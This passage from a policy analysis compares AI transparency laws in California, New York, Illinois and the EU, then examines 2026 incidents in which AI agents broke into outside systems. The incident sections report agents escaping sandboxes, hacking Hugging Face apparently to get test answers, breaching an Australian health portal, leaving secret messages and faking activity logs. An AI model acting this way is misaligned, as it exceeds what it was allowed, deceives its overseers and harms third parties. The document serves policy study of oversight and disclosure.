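In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) also criticised late amendments that narrowed which employees are protected. The new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Larkspur, they would cover the safety researcher but perhaps not an engineer in another department who came across the same evidence. They would not cover a contractor, whom SB 1047 would have protected.

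The engineer would still have some protection, because SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report that their employer has broken the law. But if Larkspur did something dangerous without breaking any rules, only the safety researcher could rely on SB 53 when reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. Extending these rights to all employees and contractors would add little paperwork, so the burden on companies is a weak argument for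 covering so few people.

### The industry's objections

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to California's 1970 environmental review law. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) explains that CEQA seemed a simple requirement at first but led to long legal battles that made it hard to build anything. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Anthropic supported the bill and said it would formalise what leading companies already did.

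The comparison with CEQA overlooks who can enforce each law. Neighbours and campaign groups can sue under CEQA, and their suits cause much of the delay. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and a developer does not need anyone's approval before it releases a model. SB 53's duties can still grow over time, as those under Sarbanes-Oxley did. OpenAI itself called for a stronger version of the law in 2026.

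The trade group is right that a company can pay a penalty without having hurt anyone, but a law that penalised only tangible harm would produce no information until after a disaster. The complaint about unclear standards is more persuasive, as the argument over OpenAI's framework shows. A company can reduce the uncertainty, though, by writing its promises clearly.

### Compelled speech

SB 53 also faces the First Amendment objection that Perault raises against disclosure requirements. Courts usually let the state require a company to disclose uncontroversial facts about a product, but they are much more suspicious when the state makes a company express an opinion.

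The most relevant precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a content moderation case that Perault cites. The federal appeals court for California and other western states decided it in September 2024. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A lower court had treated the requirement as an ordinary business disclosure. The appeals court disagreed because the reports would make companies reveal their views on politically divisive subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and concluded that the reporting requirement would probably fail.

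A developer could argue that SB 53 does something similar. The state defines catastrophic risk, and the company must say how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe and what should be done about it, two questions on which people disagree strongly. A company that considered such risks science fiction would still have to write a framework for managing them.

California could reply that a safety framework describes how a company controls its own product, whereas the social media reports concerned users' opinions. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and wording. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is among the most compelling interests a state can have. California would find it harder to show that no requirement with less effect on speech would serve that purpose nearly as well.

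In December 2025, xAI sued to stop another California AI disclosure law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing in part that it too compels speech. A company challenging SB 53's risk assessments might have a stronger free-speech argument than xAI, because the contents of training data are a matter of fact, but xAI has a stronger claim that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

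SB 53's incident reporting and whistleblower provisions are less exposed to this challenge than its framework requirement, because incident reports are mostly factual and the whistleblower protections cover employees who choose to speak. Both could survive if a court struck down the framework requirement, since under SB 53 any provision that can operate without the invalid one stays in effect. But the penalty for breaking a framework would then have little left to enforce, and the state would lose its main way of holding a company to its safety promises.

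## The laws of New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws that reuse most of California's SB 53, and the European Union has more demanding rules. All four governments make the largest developers write a safety framework, report on their models and notify officials of serious incidents. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The institute generally favours free markets, so his support suggests that the duties appeal to some people who distrust regulation.

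The four laws are weaker evidence than four independent laws would be, because the three state laws share a text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a common template behind them, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states probably coordinated on purpose. Illinois repeats California's definition of a catastrophic risk almost word for word. Legislators in all three states found the same duties acceptable, but they did not arrive at them independently. The European Union wrote its rules separately and published them before Newsom signed California's SB 53, so the overlap between the European and Californian rules is more informative. However, both borrowed from safety frameworks that the companies had already written.

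### New York

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version, like SB 1047, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated amendments with legislators, and she signed the final text on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

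The amendments removed the ban on risky releases. They also adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noticed state bills shifting from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

New York is a worrying example for people who wanted the ban. The case for disclosure is weakest when it replaces a stronger rule that legislators could have passed, and New York's legislators had passed one. But the governor could have vetoed the whole bill, which would have left the state with neither the ban nor the disclosure requirements.

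The final law still differs from California's in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. If Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, discovered on 3 July that its model had deceived it in a reportable way, its report would be due by 6 July in New York and by 18 July in California. Kodama and Chen add that New York requires more detailed safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law has no whistleblower protection of its own.

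New York also chose a stronger supervisor. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law, and large developers must register with it. The department already makes financial companies report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to run an incident reporting system, although it has much less experience with AI models. The office can also write rules under the law, which lets it update the details without waiting for the legislature. This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, though a company that dislikes uncertainty may prefer California's slower method.

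### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours, and it defines the start of that period more precisely than California does. California's 15 days run from the "discovery" of an incident, but SB 53 does not define "discovery". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The report needs only the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and the developer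 may amend it later. It goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's, so it also leaves out the theft of model weights if nobody is hurt, and the shorter deadline doesn't apply to such thefts.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement every year. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. This requirement looks a little like a licence, but the Act does not let the agency refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, which is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

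Each registered company must also pay a share of the agency's cost of administering the Act. This makes the public cost of disclosure visible and gives the agency money to hire people who can read the reports. However, because so few companies share the cost, they may press the state to keep the office small.

Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them.

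### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Act differs most from the California and New York laws in requiring a yearly independent audit, beginning in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts that supporters had wanted an audit requirement in both earlier laws, but neither final version included one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore presents the Act as a move from transparency to verification.

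The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make it read them on company premises and forbid it from taking notes or making copies.

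The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and model reports. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must also check whether the company has kept the promises it made there. In the report, the auditor describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

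The check is weaker because the duty to report incidents is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor does not have to establish whether the company reported them all. State officials also receive a redacted report. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says companies must share the full version with the state, but the Act requires them to send a redacted copy and allows redactions even when officials ask for access. The same article says incident reporting starts in 2028, but the Act takes effect in 2027 and sets no later date for its section on incidents. Companies will have to pay for a lot of legal advice if lawyers disagree about such basic points.

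### How the European rules work

The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice. Article 55 of the Act applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code explains in detail how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not, as well as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

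A company that signs the EU's code of practice writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework has to define levels of risk and state in advance which the company would find unacceptable. Before releasing a model, the company normally sends the office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes test results, a description of the safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. The company must update the report when the risks change materially.

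The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, by contrast, the framework and the model report are public, and only the reports on incidents and internal use are confidential. The European arrangement lets a company explain a weakness in its safeguards without telling attackers about it, but it is less useful to everyone outside the AI Office, such as a member of Congress who wants to know whether American models need stricter rules.

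Incident reports also contain more. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines in the Code:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Until the company resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports have to trace the chain of events, identify the root cause and describe what the company did or recommends doing about it. Illinois asks for "a short and plain statement". That could alert a regulator to an incident, but a legislator trying to prevent the next one would learn much more from the European report.

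It is less clear which incidents a company must report. LawAI points out that the duty depends on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may partly explain this and would prefer a broader interpretation that matched the duty's purpose.

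### Where Europe goes beyond disclosure

Some of the Code's rules are substantive. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights, while the Code sets a minimum level of protection. That protection must be good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, disloyal employees, and models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. Kodama and Chen report that evaluators should have enough computing power and staff and, if security permits, access to versions of the model with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. A company that had already planned a month of testing would lose little time, but one hurrying to match a competitor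 might have to delay its release by several weeks, which could cost far more than writing the documents.

A signatory also promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for this judgment, but the Code requires it to have some, and the AI Office can challenge weak ones. California can enforce the criteria a company wrote down but cannot reject them as too lenient.

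OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the safety chapter, though xAI signed no other part of the Code. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its detail, since Article 55 does not mention 20 days of access or reports every four weeks.

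Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. It can choose its own methods if it shows that they satisfy Article 55, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

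Companies were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkspur, with $2 billion of revenue, could be fined up to $60 million, which is 60 times California's maximum for a single violation.

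Evidence on the cost of meeting these requirements is poor. The impact assessment that the Commission published with its original proposal in 2021 dealt with AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Its figures do not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which were added later in the negotiations. The length of the Code suggests that a European model report takes much more work than a Californian one. A careful company should already have much of the material, such as test results and security plans.

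| Regime | Main duties | Who receives the information | Incident deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model report, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework, and registration | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None required |
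| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, plus registration | The public; the emergency management agency and attorney general for incidents | 72 hours | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed framework and model report, incident reports, minimum security | AI Office; the public may get summaries | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators for most new models |

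When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the three states either shorten the deadline to 24 hours or require the developer to alert a suitable authority within that time.

### Are audits still low-regret?

Illinois requires only a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what it promised. An adequacy audit, which checks whether what the company did was enough, would need a safety standard from outside the company.

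A compliance audit arguably passes the neutrality test. The auditor only has to judge whether the company ran the tests in its framework and acted on the results, not how likely a catastrophe is. The votes in Illinois suggest that legislators could agree on such audits without first agreeing about AI. So does the position Dean Ball took in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, before he joined OpenAI. He opposed licensing because he thought no single body could understand such a broad range of risks and a licence would concentrate too much power. But he believed private companies could do much of the verification of developers' safety claims.

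The audit should also be useful under most later policies, because a licensing agency, a court and a government that wants to leave the industry alone would all prefer statements that someone has checked. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records would at least have had to give an independent opinion on whether the company had broken its framework.

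Critics can reply that auditors will have to decide what is safe enough. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has settled what these are for a test of whether a model can deceive its developer. If a developer promises "rigorous" testing in its framework, the auditor has to decide what rigorous means, and may end up setting the safety standard that the legislature avoided setting.

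The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It argues that the duties the blueprint lists have to be carried out in sequence, and that audits and comparable reports depend on steps the blueprint leaves out. If that is right, requiring audits before there are agreed methods will produce reports that differ mainly because the auditors work differently.

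Some advocates would solve the problem by having the government set the standard. ARI wants officials to issue binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle and to accredit and supervise the verifiers. In the final phase of its plan, the government would assign one verifier to each type of risk, so developers could no longer choose their own. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that private auditors should never replace government authority. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further, proposing a licence requirement for every frontier model, based on audits against standards from a neutral technical agency.

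These policies may be good, but they are not neutral. Officials who write a standard for what is adequate must decide how much risk is acceptable, which is one of the disputes that disclosure was supposed to leave open. Someone who thinks extreme risks are very unlikely would want a much looser standard than someone who expects them soon.

A compliance audit avoids this difficulty but gives companies an incentive to promise less. A company that promises ten safety tests and completes nine has a deviation to explain, while a rival that promises three easy tests and completes them all gets a clean report. The reader of a clean audit therefore also has to read the framework. Companies already have this incentive when a state can fine them for breaking their promises, and regular audits strengthen it.

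Even an honest audit can also miss things. For a rough idea of how much reassurance a clean report should give, let *b* be the chance that a company has seriously broken its framework and *d* the chance that the auditor detects a serious breach. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, then:

chance of a breach after a clean audit = *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*)

Suppose *b* is 20 percent. The study that GAO cites found that financial auditors gave early warning at only 34 percent of the companies that later had to correct their accounts. If AI auditors did equally well, a clean report would reduce the chance of a breach from 20 to about 14 percent. If they detected 80 percent of breaches, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. Even the weaker audit is informative, but a government would be badly mistaken to treat it as proof.

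The largest developers can meet the cost test more easily. GAO found that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 when they lost their exemption from the financial audit of internal controls. If an AI safety audit cost ten times as much, because qualified people are scarce and the work is new, it would cost about 0.4 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for OpenAI or Google. Security is probably the greater worry, since every auditor is another person who could leak a company's secrets. The restrictions on copying reduce that risk but also make the auditor's work harder.

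On balance, a compliance audit is low-regret for the largest developers if nobody treats it as a certificate of safety. Adequacy audits need a separate defence, because they require legislators to decide how safe is safe enough. Parts of the European system also need a separate defence. Its detailed reports and analysis of incidents would inform almost any later policy, but its minimum level of security is a substantive rule that people should support only if they think it is right.

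### Four regimes at once

The state laws are unusually similar, although companies often complain that they form a "patchwork". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also uses that word for the laws that Illinois has joined. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill and, as MultiState reports, calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become a national standard in practice.

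A single document can meet several laws because the laws require nearly the same contents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with SB 53 costs Larkspur $2 million a year. New York and Illinois each add $200,000 for legal advice, registration and separate filings. The Illinois audit adds $2.2 million, and the more detailed European reports add $3 million. The total is $7.6 million, or 0.38 percent of Larkspur's revenue.

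On these assumptions, only $400,000 of the total comes from repeating similar duties in several states. The audit and the European reports account for $5.2 million, and a company that objected to that expense would be objecting to stricter rules, not to repetition. If the states stopped accepting the same documents and a company had to produce three entirely separate sets of frameworks and reports, these would cost $6 million instead of $2.4 million, and the public would learn little more.

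Incident reports are harder to combine than documents. If Larkspur lost control of a model and someone died, it would have 72 hours to report to New York and to two offices in Illinois, ten days to tell the AI Office, and 15 days to tell California. It could send everyone the same facts within three days, but the European report would need much more analysis later. If thieves copied Larkspur's model weights and nobody was hurt, the Code would require a report within five days, while the states' definitions of a critical safety incident would not cover the theft. In the middle of an emergency, staff would have to work out which laws applied.

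The laws may also diverge. New York's office can write new rules, the Illinois agency decides what further information the disclosure statement must contain, and California's legislature can amend its definitions. CSIS finds that governments broadly agree on the outline of frontier AI regulation but disagree on key definitions and scope. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, which takes a free-market view, concedes that companies can manage most of California's new AI laws but warns that rules often suffocate ideas "a little at a time". That fear is reasonable if each state keeps adding small duties.

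Illinois already has one way to limit the duplication. Its agency can designate a federal law that is at least as strict on incident reporting and requires comparable independent audits. A developer may then comply with the federal law instead. SB 53 has a similar option for incident reporting. But both options depend on a suitable federal law, and neither lets a developer satisfy one state by complying with another state's law. If states allowed this for documents they already define in the same way, companies would save some work and the public would lose almost nothing.

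## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of disclosure

A reporting deadline matters only if the law covers the event. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had such cases. Only one of the three state laws, California's SB 53, was in force at the time, and the European Union could not enforce its rules until August.

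### Who knew, and when

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. In June, another OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending obtained non-public files from an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May.

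| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or government was told | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
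| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | May | End of July | Google says it told authorities, date unclear | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

In three of these cases, the public first heard from someone other than the developer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI discovered its own role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. Anthropic did inform the public first, but only nine days after OpenAI's announcement had drawn attention to the problem.

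The Medicare case has the best records, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the breach, according to the Australian dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. (A count of 84 days combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took at least 29 days to send the email. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only this second period, because finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring.

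The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They rated the incident "low" in impact, and nine days passed before the warning reached the prime minister's office. A senior official also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish without mutual agreement. Confidential reports therefore need to go to an office that expects them, and even a prompt one may leave the public uninformed for a while.

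Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Google had a different reason for its silence. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because nobody was harmed and the model had stopped each time it realised the systems were real. Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its software and pays them for it. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited Gemini. But Google's claim that its model stopped is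 useful safety evidence, especially because Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly did not stop when it suspected that a target was real. Researchers could have compared the two models sooner if Google had published its account in July.

These four cases are only part of the total. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by mid-November but told investigators about more than 80. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. Not all of the losses of control were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation.

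### Did any law require a report?

California's Office of Emergency Services thinks SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report, but thought it arguably did not.

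Nobody suggests that the attack caused the deaths, injuries or huge losses that most of SB 53's definition requires, so it was reportable only if it fell under the provision on models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena divide this provision into three conditions, and a developer has to report only if the incident meets them all:

- The model must have used deception against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
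- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets this condition.
- The incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

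The case for deception grew stronger in late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, when the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The finding does not settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it shows the flaw in the definition. A company has to decide what an incident proves before it knows whether it must report it, and officials cannot make that judgment themselves without the report.

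KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is a slight overstatement, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke deception.

SB 53 probably did not cover the other cases either. None involved a known injury, and an agent that enters a stranger's system has not necessarily deceived its developer. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. Some of these events may have appeared in the developers' confidential summaries of internal risks, but outsiders cannot check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

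The European rules cover more, since the Code of Practice requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it is less clear that the law required it to. The Code's example of a serious breach is the theft of a model's weights, which suggests a failure of the developer's own security rather than an attack on someone else. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, also excludes models used for research before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. That argument is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside an unreleased model.

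OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare incident. If the Code's five-day deadline applied and ran from 12 August, a report was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. It is unclear whether the Act covers harm to an Australian government website. It is also unclear whether Anthropic reported its three cases to the AI Office. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, which could mean the police, the AI Office or both.

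### A broader definition and an earlier warning

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report any incident likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures could all qualify. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to trigger a report, but an incident would no longer have to involve either. A company could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident.

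The Office of Emergency Services replied to critics that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, but the more than 80 incidents OpenAI admitted give a rough idea of how much work a much broader duty would involve. Suppose each short notice took ten hours, including a lawyer's time. Eighty notices would take 800 hours, less than half of one full-time job. If every incident required a 200-hour analysis, the total would be 16,000 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. OpenAI could staff either, but the state office would struggle to read so many long analyses if several developers sent them. It makes more sense to ask for short notices about many incidents and full reports on a few.

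A broader definition of reportable incidents in SB 53 might have produced a warning before the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed by late May that agents had reached the open internet. If the law had covered escapes from a test environment, OpenAI would have had to report this within 15 days, by about 10 June, roughly a week before the Medicare breach and a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

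It is much less certain whether the warning would have prevented anything. OpenAI already had the information and acknowledged in August that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. California officials would have had the same facts, but less expertise and no power to stop the tests. A compulsory report might still have made senior managers take the problem seriously, and the state could have warned other developers to check their own test environments.

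### What disclosure changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued. It's hard to say how much disclosure contributed to these decisions. OpenAI's managers would have known about the attack even if the public hadn't, and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra, gave them another reason for caution. Public attention probably made it harder to continue as before, but a competitor that disclosed nothing would not have faced that pressure.

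The pause did not solve the problem. According to California's complaint, another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours.

Disclosure also led to outside investigations, which varied in scope. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how its agents behaved. Their 91-page report established that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, according to Mission Local. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had investigated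 the problem properly. Their report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but little about the company's decisions.

Government investigators could go beyond those limits. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, criticising it for not confirming that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was also more than outside researchers had found. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI too, with little success. Voluntary disclosure gave investigators a starting point, but some of the most important facts emerged only when officials asked for them.

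### OpenAI changes its position

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and by requiring stronger security throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

A requirement to monitor models is a substantive rule that goes beyond disclosure, and it addresses the 54 days in which OpenAI may not have known about the Medicare breach. But OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly. A model's conduct would count only if it could both bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would qualify. An agent's escape to the open internet, like the one OpenAI noticed in May, might not, even though it would be the more useful warning.

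OpenAI's critics were divided. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. The idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers, and he thought it helped for OpenAI to say so. The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that the company was advertising how well its unreleased models could hack and then taking credit for slowing them down. Both could be right, since a proposal can serve a company's interests and still improve the law, provided legislators do not simply adopt the company's definitions.

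OpenAI also began publishing incidents under its own framework in September, starting with six not previously disclosed. Australian officials understood that it would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. These timelines are an improvement on 83 days, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and can change the policy at any time.

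### Newsom's recommendations

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws. Some of these changes would revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events that developers must report. He released the recommendations on 18 November.

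Several of them would require developers to report more kinds of incident, to report them within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to CalMatters, whistleblower protection would also cover contractors and former employees. Broadening the definition of an incident matters more than shortening the deadline, because under the present definition a 48-hour deadline would not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident.

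Other recommendations are substantive rules. The state would set safety standards, and licensed independent organisations would test models against them throughout training and use. Officials might assign these organisations to developers, because testers have a reason to please a company that chooses them. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as an AI model designing its successor without human input.

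The shutdown power would be the largest change. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

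None of this is binding until legislators pass it. The reporting changes still pass the neutrality test, but the full package does not. A libertarian who wants better information about AI could support the broader incident reports but reject the cap on self-improvement, which someone who fears a catastrophe might consider the most important item.

### Evidence for better rules, or rules too late?

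Supporters of disclosure predicted that better information would lead to better rules, and much of what happened fits that prediction. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack let outside experts ask precise questions. METR's report revealed behaviour that few people had expected. Newsom's order responded directly to the hackings. Without this information, legislators might have ignored the problem or banned the wrong thing.

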